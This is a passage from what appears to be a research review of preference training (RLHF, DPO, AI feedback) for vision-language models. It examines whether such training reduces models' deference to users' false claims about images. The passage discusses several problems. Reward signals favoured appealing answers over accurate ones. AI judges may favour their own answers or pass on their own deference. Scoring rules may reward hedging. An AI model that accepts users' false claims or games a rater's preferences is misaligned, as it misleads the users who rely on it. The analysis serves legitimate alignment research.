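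The MMHal-Bench score did rise with Fact-RLHF, but the ablation does not show which ingredient was responsible, because Fact-RLHF combines the captions, the correctness term and the length term. The gain came from more informative answers, which the scale rewards even when they contain a hallucination, rather than from fewer hallucinated answers. The hallucination rate barely changed in the preference stage, going from 67% to 68% for the 7B model and from 55% to 57% for the 13B model, or one or two more answers out of 96. These figures do not support the paper's claim that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs".

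POPE shows more clearly what changed. The correct answer to half of its questions is "yes", so we can calculate from the published scores how often a model says "yes" wrongly and how often it says it correctly. The figures below are for POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

| Model | "Yes" when the object is absent | "Yes" when the object is present |
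|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B | 70% | 96% |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 7B | 19% | 80% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 13% | 75% |
| LLaVA-SFT+, 13B | 11% | 76% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 8% | 73% |

By far the largest change came with the new SFT data, which included 83,000 yes/no questions. The preference stage then made both models a little less likely to say "yes", whether or not the object was there, and their accuracy barely changed. This resembles overcorrection but does not establish it, because POPE's neutral questions contain no claims by users.

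### False claims in LLaVA-RLHF's prompts

Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each conversation for reinforcement learning, because the later turns contained hallucinations that GPT-4 had introduced. The model therefore received no training on follow-up turns, including those in which a user disputes its answer.

The 10,000 rated conversations could include earlier turns, but GPT-4 wrote the user's side from descriptions of the image, so the users probably don't insist on mistakes. The data also lacks answers suggested by the user. Multiple-choice questions list wrong options, but the user doesn't endorse any of them.

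False presuppositions probably occurred in the training data only by accident, when GPT-4 misread a caption and wrote a question about something that wasn't in the image. Nobody seems to have counted such cases. Sun and colleagues showcase the finished model with a question that contains a false presupposition, about the rider of a parked motorcycle, but this example illustrates the model's output rather than its training data.

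LLaVA-RLHF's preference data therefore reflect an instruction to favour the answer that better matched the image, but they include almost no examples of users being wrong. If the preference stage lowered deference, it did so either by making the model more cautious in general or by teaching it to check the image. The scores above fit the first explanation better.

### RLHF-V: correcting one answer

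Sun and colleagues also tried using their reward model without reinforcement learning, by filtering out between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's training data according to the reward model's scores and fine-tuning a model on the rest. The LLaVA-Bench score rose by less than a point, and scores on the other tests barely changed. They give two explanations. One is that the reward model was too weak. The other is that a model trained only on good examples never sees its own mistakes marked as mistakes. A correction does mark them, because it shows the model's own error together with the text that should have replaced it.

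Yu and colleagues built RLHF-V on this idea. They collected about 1,400 prompts and had Muffin, a 13B vision-language model from 2023, answer them. Human annotators then rewrote only the hallucinated segments of each answer. Each corrected answer was paired with the original and treated as the preferred one. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers, 10% attributes such as colour, and 5% actions.

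RLHF-V gives two reasons for preferring corrections to comparisons. First, when two long answers contain different errors, raters often cannot agree on which is better, and even a clear choice does not show what the right answer would have been. Second, two independently written answers differ in wording, length and tone as well as accuracy, and the model may learn to imitate those differences instead. A corrected answer differs from the original mainly where the original was wrong. This leaves much less room to reward a pleasing style, which was the weakness of ordinary RLHF in Sun and colleagues' ablation.

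For training, Yu and colleagues used DPO but gave the corrected segments extra weight. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Their version replaces this sum with a weighted average, here in slightly adapted notation:

$$\log \tilde\pi(y\mid I,x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log \pi(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log \pi(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})\right]$$

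Here $y_i$ is a token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. The set $y_u$ contains the tokens the annotator left unchanged, and $y_c$ contains those in the corrected segments. Dividing by the total weight, $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$, keeps answers from gaining an advantage by being long. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma=5$. In an answer of 60 tokens with 10 in corrected segments, those 10 tokens carry half of the total weight, compared with one sixth if all tokens counted equally. In the DPO loss, they replace the ordinary log-probability with $\log\tilde\pi$ for both the model in training and the reference model. Their $\beta$ of 0.5 isn't comparable with values for standard DPO, because it multiplies a per-token average rather than a sum.

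Yu and colleagues also made two changes to the training recipe that did not involve preferences. They fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with human answers, and they stopped cropping training images at random, a common way to add variety. Cropping can teach a model something very close to deference. If a crop cuts the cat out of an image, but the training question is still "What colour is the cat?" and the training answer is still "grey", the model learns to name a colour for a cat it can't see.

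### Half of the improvement came before the preferences

Yu and colleagues tested their models mainly with MHumanEval, in which human annotators looked for errors in 146 responses, made up of 50 detailed descriptions and 96 answers to the MMHal-Bench questions. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one error of each kind. The last column covers MMHal-Bench alone. Humans judged those answers too, because Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from the benchmark's incomplete annotations.

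| Version | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| RLHF-V with standard DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| Full RLHF-V | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |
| Full RLHF-V, but with cropping | 59.6 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 54.2 |

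The overall rate fell from 74.7% for Muffin to 55.5% for the finished RLHF-V, but exactly half of that fall came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, before any training on preference pairs. Comparing only those two models would therefore make the effect of human feedback look twice as large as it was.

How much each training stage helped depended on the type of error. VQAv2 fine-tuning produced most of the reduction in errors about numbers, but none in errors about objects or positions. The model mentioned absent objects less often only after the preference stage, when it trained on corrections. This suggests that the preference stage matters more for deference, since a user who asks about a cat that isn't there is inviting an object error.

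The kind of prompt also matters. If the MMHal-Bench column uses the same human labels as the overall rate, subtraction gives the results for the 50 descriptions. Muffin made errors in 43 of them, the VQAv2 version in 39 and the full method in 31, so the corrections account for 8 of the 12 descriptions that improved. On the 96 questions, the counts were 66, 56 and 50, so the corrections account for 6 of the 16 answers that improved. The corrections mostly taught the model to write more accurate descriptions, whereas deference shows up when a model answers a user's question.

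Several of these differences mean little because the samples are so small. Each answer on MHumanEval counts for 0.7 percentage points, so segment-weighted DPO beat standard DPO by only three answers out of 146. The version with cropping made more errors overall but fewer about objects. If cropping taught models to accept absent objects, we would expect more object errors. The 34.8% cut in hallucination rate reported in the paper's summary is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any error fell by about 26% in relative terms.

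The improvement was much larger on Object HalBench, which counts absent objects mentioned in detailed descriptions. The share of descriptions that mentioned at least one fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. This test most closely resembles the training data, because many of the prompts behind the corrected responses asked for descriptions. The model lost little helpfulness. On LLaVA-Bench, its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its scores for detailed description and complex reasoning fell by 4.4 and 6.1 points.

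### Whether corrections beat comparisons

To compare the two kinds of feedback, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with the 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucination fell much more slowly, and it took roughly ten times as many comparisons to match the effect of about 200 corrections. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of corrections to clearer labels and more direct feedback. This is plausible, but the corrections were also edits of Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons were between answers by LLaVA-SFT+. Muffin may have learned more from its own mistakes than from another model's. In line with this, the same corrections helped much less when Yu and colleagues used them to train LLaVA, whose hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

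They also tested whether models name objects because a scene makes them likely, such as a person in a street. For each of four kinds of scene, they took the ten most common objects and compared how often models invented them in that scene and in images generally. The rate was higher in the matching scenes by 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 5.2 points for LLaVA-RLHF and 1.7 points for RLHF-V. A model that tends to invent objects typical of a scene may also be more likely to accept a user's false claim that they are present, so reducing this tendency could lower deference. But the comparison doesn't include Muffin, so it is unclear how much of RLHF-V's advantage came from the corrections.

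Later training can easily undo such gains. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 detailed image descriptions written by GPT-4V, a stronger model at the time. The share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%, well above Muffin's starting rate. They attribute the rise to training the model to imitate more detail than it can perceive, which teaches it to make details up. A model's deference could change in the same way if SFT follows the preference stage, so a test of the released model may not reflect the effect of the preference data.

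### False claims in RLHF-V's prompts

RLHF-V's prompts, like LLaVA-RLHF's, leave users almost no room to make false claims about the image. Yu and colleagues list 16 prompts that GPT-4 wrote, such as "What are the key features you observe in the image?", and none makes a specific claim that could be false. The other prompts came from Muffin's instruction data, which language models had generated from text annotations, and some of those may accidentally contain a false presupposition. Yu and colleagues describe no prompts in which the user suggests an answer or pushes back.

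RLHF-V's correction method would suit false claims well, because annotators can write the corrections that a highly deferential model rarely produces. If a model answers "The cat is grey" when the picture has no cat, an annotator has to replace the whole answer with something like "There is no cat in this picture". Adding a few hundred prompts with false claims, and as many with true ones as a control, would have made RLHF-V a direct test of whether human feedback can reduce deference.

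Without such prompts, the evidence is indirect. RLHF-V learned to mention fewer absent objects when nobody had suggested them. This may carry over to a question that presupposes an absent cat, since both require the model to detect that something is missing. There is less reason to expect it to carry over to pushback, where the model has already detected the absence and the user disputes it.

### A re-comparison in 2025

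Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO often cannot teach a model expert corrections like RLHF-V's, because the model would hardly ever have written them before training. DPO penalises departures from the starting model, and the penalty grows without limit as that model's probability for the better answer approaches zero. They conclude that a model can never learn an answer that was practically impossible for it before training.

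Taken literally, "never" is too strong. By the formula given earlier for the optimal solution, with $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 1.6 points is enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to about 90%. But real training stops far short of the optimum, and their measurements support their claim in practice. They tested 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability the model assigned to the revisions.

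To address this problem, they first run SFT on the corrected answers to make them likely, then run DPO. The same problem arises with a model that nearly always accepts false claims, because it is unlikely to answer "There is no cat." Written corrections may therefore do little for the most deferential models unless SFT first makes such answers likely, in which case part of the improvement is due to SFT.

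To compare their method with others, Yang and colleagues retested several models, including LLaVA-RLHF, under the same conditions. AMBER, like Object HalBench, measures hallucinations in descriptions. The first two numeric columns give the share of descriptions with a hallucination.

| Model | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE accuracy (adversarial) |
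|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 34.7% | 55.7% | 2.01 | 61% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 46.6% | 58.0% | 1.88 | 71% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B, after SFT on corrections | 23.2% | 28.0% | 2.41 | 52% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B, after SFT and DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 2.83 | 45% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 31.8% | 51.0% | 2.48 | 52% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 38.6% | 44.7% | 2.27 | 64% | 82.5% |

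LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+, an earlier model with different training data from LLaVA-1.5. The table lists it as an addition to LLaVA-1.5, but its lower scores on nearly every test don't show that RLHF made LLaVA-1.5 worse, because the two rows aren't the same model before and after RLHF. A fairer reading is that the better pretraining and SFT of LLaVA-1.5 helped more than the preference stage of LLaVA-RLHF. Yang and colleagues also placed RLHF-V under LLaVA-1.5, using an entry copied from another paper, although the original RLHF-V started from Muffin.

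Scores for the same model also vary from paper to paper. For LLaVA-RLHF 13B, Sun and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 57% on MMHal-Bench, Yang and colleagues report 64%, and Yu and colleagues report 66% from human evaluation. These differences are larger than most effects of the preference stage within a single paper, so a before-and-after comparison is reliable only when one team tested both versions in the same way.

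Yang and colleagues' model provides such a comparison, and its results resemble those of RLHF-V. SFT on the corrections accounts for half of the total improvement on AMBER and about two thirds on Object HalBench. The POPE results are more worrying, because the model became much more reluctant to confirm that an object was in the picture. By the same calculation from accuracy and precision, LLaVA-1.5 7B said "yes" to 80% of the questions about present objects and 10% of those about absent ones. After SFT on the corrections, the rates were 68% and 3%, and DPO barely changed them. Yang and colleagues describe the finished model as slightly conservative. It also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the images.

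None of the four benchmarks contains suggested answers or pushback. Only MMHal-Bench has questions with false presuppositions, and the table doesn't report results for those dozen questions separately.

### MM-RLHF: more feedback, still no test of deference

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the largest human-labelled dataset discussed here. More than 50 annotators spent two months rating answers to about 30,000 prompts on images, videos and safety. They scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers and explained their rankings, which produced over 120,000 preference pairs. Each question that called for a long answer took more than eight minutes to annotate on average. LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each, too little to pay for that much care.

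Some features of the dataset should help models learn to correct false claims. The answers come from several strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is more likely that one corrects the user while another does not. If all the answers were poor, the annotators wrote a correct one themselves, so even a false claim that every model accepted could yield a useful pair. The prompts may also include some false presuppositions, because one source was LRV-Instruction, a dataset in which some questions call for negative answers. But the published breakdown sorts prompts only by length and format, so it doesn't show how often the user is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also split all conversations into single turns, which were better suited to generating answers, and so lost any pushback in the originals.

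Their reward model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Its scores matched the human ranking on 85% of 170 test pairs, compared with 75% for a version without critiques. In principle, the model could write in its critique that the user's cat does not exist. But on prompts with short answers, the format of most questions about a single object, the version with critiques did worse, at 71% against 79%. Each category had only ten prompts, so this difference may be due to chance.

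Zhang and colleagues then trained three models on the pairs with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose reward-model scores differ more. The results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a 2024 model, were much like those for LLaVA-RLHF. Human feedback made the model considerably more appealing but only a little more accurate about what is in an image. Its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, while its hallucination rate stayed at 38.54%, or 37 answers out of 96. Its win rate in a test of users' preferences between models rose from 15.2% to 37.2%. Object hallucinations in descriptions fell slightly, from 44.0% to 41.7%, and accuracy on POPE rose by about one point or less.

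Zhang and colleagues used 27 benchmarks in ten categories, from chart reading to resisting requests for harmful content. Three cover hallucination: MMHal-Bench, POPE and Object HalBench. Yang and colleagues used the same three, plus AMBER. None of the 27 is a dedicated test of deference. Training on 120,000 human preferences could make an SFT model more popular with users but also make it give in to false claims twice as often, and none of these scores would show the increase.

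## AI feedback: VLFeedback and the models trained on it

Human feedback on the scale of MM-RLHF is slow to collect. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model from 2023, to rate answers, at a reported cost of 0.4 cents per prompt. They collected 82,385 prompts about some 67,000 images. Each prompt was answered by at least four models drawn at random from a pool of twelve, which included GPT-4V itself and two versions of LLaVA-RLHF. GPT-4V was given the image, the prompt and the answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether it matches the image) and ethical considerations.

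To turn these ratings into preference pairs, Li and colleagues averaged the three scores:

$$\bar s(y)=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(s^{h}(y)+s^{v}(y)+s^{e}(y)\big)$$

Here $s^h$, $s^v$ and $s^e$ are the scores for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. The researchers compared every pair of answers to a prompt, marked the answer with the higher average score as better and discarded ties. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, so the prompts could have produced about 494,000 pairs. The dataset has 399,400, which suggests that roughly a fifth were ties. The DPO loss ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of a third of a point counts as much as a lead of four points.

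### How averaging can reward a false answer

Take the question about the colour of the absent cat again. The ratings below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no cat in this picture." | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| "The cat is grey and is sitting by the red car", rated leniently for faithfulness | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| The same answer, rated strictly for faithfulness | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 |

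The false answer has the higher average under the lenient rating, so training on the pair rewards deference, but the correction has the higher average under the strict rating. If the false answer scores 2 for faithfulness, the averages are equal and the pair drops out. When the ethics scores are equal, a correction has the higher average only if it scores further ahead on faithfulness than it falls behind on helpfulness.

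It is unclear whether GPT-4V would rate a correction as unhelpful. It was told to judge whether the answer "directly addresses the user's request", but not what to do when the request rests on a mistake. Li and colleagues print two examples in which GPT-4V disagreed with all the human annotators, and it scored helpfulness differently in each. In one, the question was whether there was a clock with a white frame on the wall. GPT-4V gave both "yes" and "no" 5 points for helpfulness, so the faithfulness scores of 1 and 5 decided the pair. In the other, it gave a short description of a cow and a calf only 1 point for helpfulness on the grounds that there was no calf, so the supposed error lowered both the helpfulness and faithfulness scores. If GPT-4V scored an answer describing an invented cat the same way, that false answer would average 2.33 and lose clearly.

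The clock example also shows the limits of the faithfulness score. Human annotators said the clock was there, but GPT-4V missed it and preferred the answer that denied it. In the cow example, the longer answer won with a faithfulness score of 3, although the annotators agreed that it contained hallucinations. So a lenient score like the one in the table is realistic.

Helpfulness and faithfulness scores were distributed similarly over the whole dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that an answer's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness score. If so, a fluent answer about the cat would score higher on both. Faithfulness could also influence the helpfulness score, as it did with the calf, and then averaging the two would do little harm. The two LLaVA-RLHF models were the only ones in the pool whose answers averaged higher for helpfulness than for faithfulness (3.41 against 3.33, and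 3.28 against 3.21). This fits the earlier evidence that their preference stage made answers more appealing rather than more accurate.

Neither this paper nor its earlier version, *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), includes an ablation by rating aspect, which would show how much averaging the ratings matters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may not be the best rule and that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. Anyone with the separate ratings could rebuild the pairs by ranking answers by faithfulness and using helpfulness only to break ties, as LLaVA-RLHF's raters were told to do, and then compare the resulting models.

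### False claims in the prompts

Unlike LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, VLFeedback draws on sources that contain deliberately false claims. LRV-Instruction supplied 12,357 prompts, or 15% of the total. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built it for *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* by having GPT-4 write instructions from text annotations of images. Some instructions fit the image, while others mention things that are not there, give real objects the wrong attributes, or alter facts such as names and dates. One apparently misleading instruction tells the model to observe a rainbow-coloured sign reading "Le Louvre" and adds that the sign can't be missed.

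ComVint, which Li and colleagues say introduces misleading queries, supplied another 2,384 prompts, or 3%. The two sources together make up 18% of the prompts, so at most 18% contain deliberately false claims. Li and colleagues do not report the true share, but it must be lower, because LRV-Instruction also contains accurate instructions and neutral questions, such as the one about the clock. If half of the LRV-Instruction prompts were misleading, those would make up 7.5% of the dataset. The paper describes no prompts in which a user disputes an earlier answer.

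The misleading prompts probably produced many mixed pairs, because the answers came from models of very different quality. VLFeedback is therefore well suited to the check for agreement described earlier, but no one seems to have published such a check.

Even if the corrections are usually preferred, they may have little effect on the trained model because they are a small part of the data. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 2,127 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, 2.6% of the total. Training on the whole dataset made no significant difference to safety, but training on these prompts alone raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19. Training only on the misleading prompts could likewise change deference more than training on the full dataset does.

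Training on LRV-Instruction has reduced a tendency related to deference, answering "yes" to everything. Liu and colleagues used the dataset for SFT on mPLUG-Owl, a 2023 model. Accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on negative test questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones, so there was no sign of overcorrection. But the improvement came from SFT, and the test questions were neutral.

### Silkie and its starting model

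Silkie is Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, trained with DPO on VLFeedback. Li and colleagues compared it with three other versions of the same model. One was trained with SFT on GPT-4V's answers from the dataset. The other two were trained with DPO but without the ratings. In one, the preferred answer was always the longest, and in the other it was always GPT-4V's.

| Model | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
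|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| SFT on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| DPO, longest answer preferred | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer preferred | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| Silkie | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |

Silkie beat Qwen-VL-Chat on every test, and the ratings mattered, since both versions of DPO without them did worse. But SFT on GPT-4V's answers raised the score on MMHal-Bench, the only hallucination test in the table, three times as much as DPO did. SFT also did better than Silkie on MME perception and MM-Vet. Silkie did better than SFT on MME cognition, MathVista and MMMU, which test reasoning.

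This pattern matches a warning from work on text models. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models (2024)* argues that AI feedback may appear to help because the model giving the feedback is more capable than the one that wrote the SFT data. If so, SFT on a stronger model's answers might work about as well, and for hallucination in Qwen-VL-Chat it worked better. So if Silkie turned out to defer less than Qwen-VL-Chat, one would need to test the SFT version before crediting the preference pairs.

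In the earlier paper, Li and colleagues found that the largest gains on MME were in reading text, recognising artworks, reasoning about code and translating, rather than in basic skills such as recognising colours and positions. Users' false claims are often about such basic facts, so Silkie may be little better than Qwen-VL-Chat at spotting them.

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an outside project that shares several members with RLHF-V, also tested both models. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat to 27.1% for Silkie, and the number of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination fell from 37 to 31 out of 96. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose only from 81.9% to 82.2%. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with GPT-4V's on 99 prompts. Silkie won against GPT-4V more often than Qwen-VL-Chat did overall (21.2% against 17.7%),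 but slightly less often on trustworthiness (38.9% against 40.9%).

The results for LLaVA-1.5 7B are similar. When Yu and colleagues trained it on a sample of VLFeedback, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 54.5% to 37.9%, while accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.8%. In both models, VLFeedback reduced invented objects in open descriptions but didn't noticeably improve the models' ability to judge whether a stated detail was right, which they need to resist false claims.

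One published example tests whether the models accept a true claim about a picture with a red flower on a wooden stool. Qwen-VL-Chat denied that any stool had a vase with a red flower, while Silkie identified it. Silkie may have recognized what was in the picture more accurately, or it may have become more likely to agree with whatever a question mentions. A single hand-picked example can't distinguish these explanations, but a matching question about an absent vase could.

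### The comparison with human corrections

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V and, separately, on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback, each made up of the best-rated and worst-rated answers to a prompt. The human corrections improved the MMHal-Bench score but lowered the scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet. The AI-rated pairs improved MME perception and MM-Vet but left the MMHal-Bench score about the same. Li and colleagues conclude that AI feedback brings broader improvement, but the human corrections did better on MMHal-Bench, the test more relevant to false answers.

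This comparison probably understates what VLFeedback can do, because it used only 1,400 prompts, less than 2% of the dataset. In another experiment, Li and colleagues found almost no change in performance until they used at least 20%. The two datasets also differ in how the answers were produced as well as who judged them, since RLHF-V's pairs contain targeted edits and VLFeedback's contain whole answers by different models.

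### Whether a model inherits the annotator's deference

An AI annotator can pass on its own deference through its ratings. GPT-4V read the user's prompt along with the answers, so a false claim in the prompt could mislead it just as it misled the models it was rating. If the prompt mentioned a cat that wasn't in the image and GPT-4V accepted the claim, it would give "There is no cat" a low score for faithfulness. A score meant to guard against deference would then reward answers that deferred to the false claim.

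GPT-4V also wrote some of the answers. If all twelve models were equally likely to be selected, one pair in six includes a GPT-4V answer. It rated its own answers at 4.70 on average, against 3.95 for the next best model, so its answers must have won most of these pairs. Li and colleagues note that it may favour its own style and level of detail. If GPT-4V accepted a false claim in a fluent answer, Silkie could have learned to do the same.

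The section on false presuppositions covers MAD-Bench, which uses deceptive prompts to test how often GPT-4V accepted false claims. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4V also made errors as a judge, regularly misjudging whether objects were present and how many there were. For their own benchmark, they therefore used the text-only GPT-4 as the judge and gave it detailed, human-checked descriptions of the images.

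GPT-4V's agreement with human raters is limited evidence that it judges responses to false claims correctly. On 200 pairs from VLFeedback, GPT-4V agreed with humans 76% of the time, as often as the humans agreed with each other. (The 2023 version reported 83.1% on 100 pairs.) Most prompts in such a sample contain no false claim, so a judge could be right about nearly all of those and still favor responses that accept the user's false claim in the rest.

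No published study seems to have measured inherited deference directly. A study could sort false claims by whether GPT-4V accepts or corrects them, then compare Silkie with Qwen-VL-Chat on each group. If Silkie inherited GPT-4V's deference, its deference rate should have risen, or fallen less, on the claims that GPT-4V accepts.

### RLAIF-V: checking claims one by one

RLAIF-V drops helpfulness from the rating. Yu and colleagues sample several answers to a prompt from the model they want to train, and a language model splits each answer into separate factual claims. They turn each claim into a yes/no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?". A vision-language model, the labeller, then answers each question from the image. An answer's score is $-n_{\mathrm{rej}}$, where $n_{\mathrm{rej}}$ is the number of claims for which the labeller finds "no"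 more likely than "yes". In each pair, the answer with fewer rejected claims counts as better. *MiniCPM-V (2024)* describes using this method in a released family of models.

Splitting answers into claims made the labels much more reliable. Humans agreed with 96.7% of the pairs labelled claim by claim, but with only 66.7% when Yu and colleagues asked the same labeller for one overall rating of each answer. The rate for VLFeedback was 92.3%. These rates count a pair as correct if the preferred answer is at least as good as the other, which is a more lenient test than the one behind VLFeedback's 76%.

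The table gives the main results, all measured by Yu and colleagues. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of answers with a hallucination, and the first of these counts only invented objects. LLaVA-NeXT 34B labelled the answers for the 7B model. The 12B model started from OmniLMM, which labelled its own answers.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
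|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 73.5 |
| RLAIF-V, 7B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 12.6 | 53.4 | 34.4 | 81.4 |
| OmniLMM, 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 36.5 | 86.5 |
| RLAIF-V, 12B | 4.5 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 88.0 |

Both trained models hallucinated less in open answers than the model that labelled their data, so a model doesn't have to inherit all of its annotator's faults. This is probably because checking a single claim is easier than writing an accurate answer, so even a model's own checks can correct what it writes.

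The same could hold for deference, since the models in *PVFH-Bench* did much better on direct questions than on questions that contained a presupposition. A labeller that receives only questions like "Is there a cat?" would not see the user's false claim, so it could mark down the answer that accepts it.

But converting statements into questions may bring back the false claim. "The cat is grey" might become "Is the cat grey?", which again presupposes a cat, and a labeller that accepts this may answer yes. The correction "There is no cat" might become "Is there no cat?", and either "yes" or "no" could mean that there is none. Asking first whether each mentioned object exists would avoid both problems, but Yu and colleagues do not describe such a step.

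The scoring rule also gives no credit for correcting the user. "I'm not sure" contains no factual claim about the image, so it gets the same top score of zero as "There is no cat". It would also score the same as a correct answer to a question about the red car. The rule could therefore teach a model to avoid committing itself, which would make it defer less to false claims but also accept fewer true ones.

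RLAIF-V samples all candidate answers from the model being trained, so that the two answers in a pair share a style and differ mainly in accuracy. But a highly deferential model again produces too few corrections. If it accepts false claims 95% of the time, ten sampled answers include at least one correction for only about 40% of prompts. Training in rounds helps, because Yu and colleagues collect new answers from the improved model four times. If acceptance fell to 70%, ten answers would almost always include a correction.

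The training prompts may have contained few false claims to correct. They came from image-description and question-answering datasets such as VQAv2 and TextVQA, and from RLHF-V's description prompts, none of which was designed to mislead. The six benchmarks in the paper measure hallucination and general ability. Neither RLAIF-V nor VLFeedback reports a dedicated test of deference to false claims.

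### Preference pairs built around false claims

A third dataset, which Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built for *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, does put false claims into the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite details in 6,000 accurate image descriptions so that they contradicted the image. They placed the false text before an ordinary request, then used the model's misled answer as the worse one in each pair and an accurate answer as the better one. No judge rated the answers, so a judge's deference could not affect these pairs. They added about 16,000 other pairs aimed at distraction by irrelevant parts of the image and at errors in long answers, and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on the combined set with DPO. They call the method HDPO.

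They then tested several versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B on 200 AMBER description prompts preceded by false text. The other versions had also been trained with DPO, but on data without such prompts. The table compares the share of descriptions containing a hallucination on this test with the share on AMBER's ordinary description prompts.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with false text |
|---|---|---|
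| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 35.1% | 85.1% |
| HA-DPO | 29.9% | 86.1% |
| SeVa | 35.6% | 86.1% |
| BPO | 33.5% | 81.2% |
| HDPO | 15.8% | 52.0% |

HA-DPO, which trains on corrected hallucinations, reduced hallucination by about 5 points on ordinary prompts but not at all when the prompt contained false information. This is the most direct evidence so far that preference training against hallucination does not always reduce deference. HDPO reduced hallucination on the misleading prompts by 33 points. Its descriptions also covered more of the objects in the images (49.5%, up from 36.3%), so the improvement did not come from saying less.

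These rates are not deference rates, because a description can contain a hallucination unrelated to the false text. Fu and colleagues built the test the same way as the training pairs, which favours their model, and they did not report how it performs on this test when trained without the misleading pairs. They also did not include prompts that begin with true text. HDPO may have learned to check the text against the image, or to ignore whatever the user says before the request. Ignoring the text would lower true-claim acceptance when a user supplies correct information that is hard to see.

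## Checking that preference training made the model use the image

The doubt about what HDPO learned applies to lower hallucination scores in general. A model can hallucinate less by saying less, hedging more or copying the style of accurate answers, without relying more on the image. One way to check whether it uses the images is to remove them and see what changes.

### Preference training without images

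In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 pairs from the dataset used to train Silkie. They then trained a second copy on the same pairs with the images removed. The second copy did about as well as the first on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. They use the term "unconditional preference" for this problem, in which the model learns which kind of answer is better without regard to the image.

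The DPO loss allows this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, split the reward that DPO implicitly gives an answer into two parts, here in simplified notation:

$$r(I,x,y)=t(x,y)+v(I,x,y)$$

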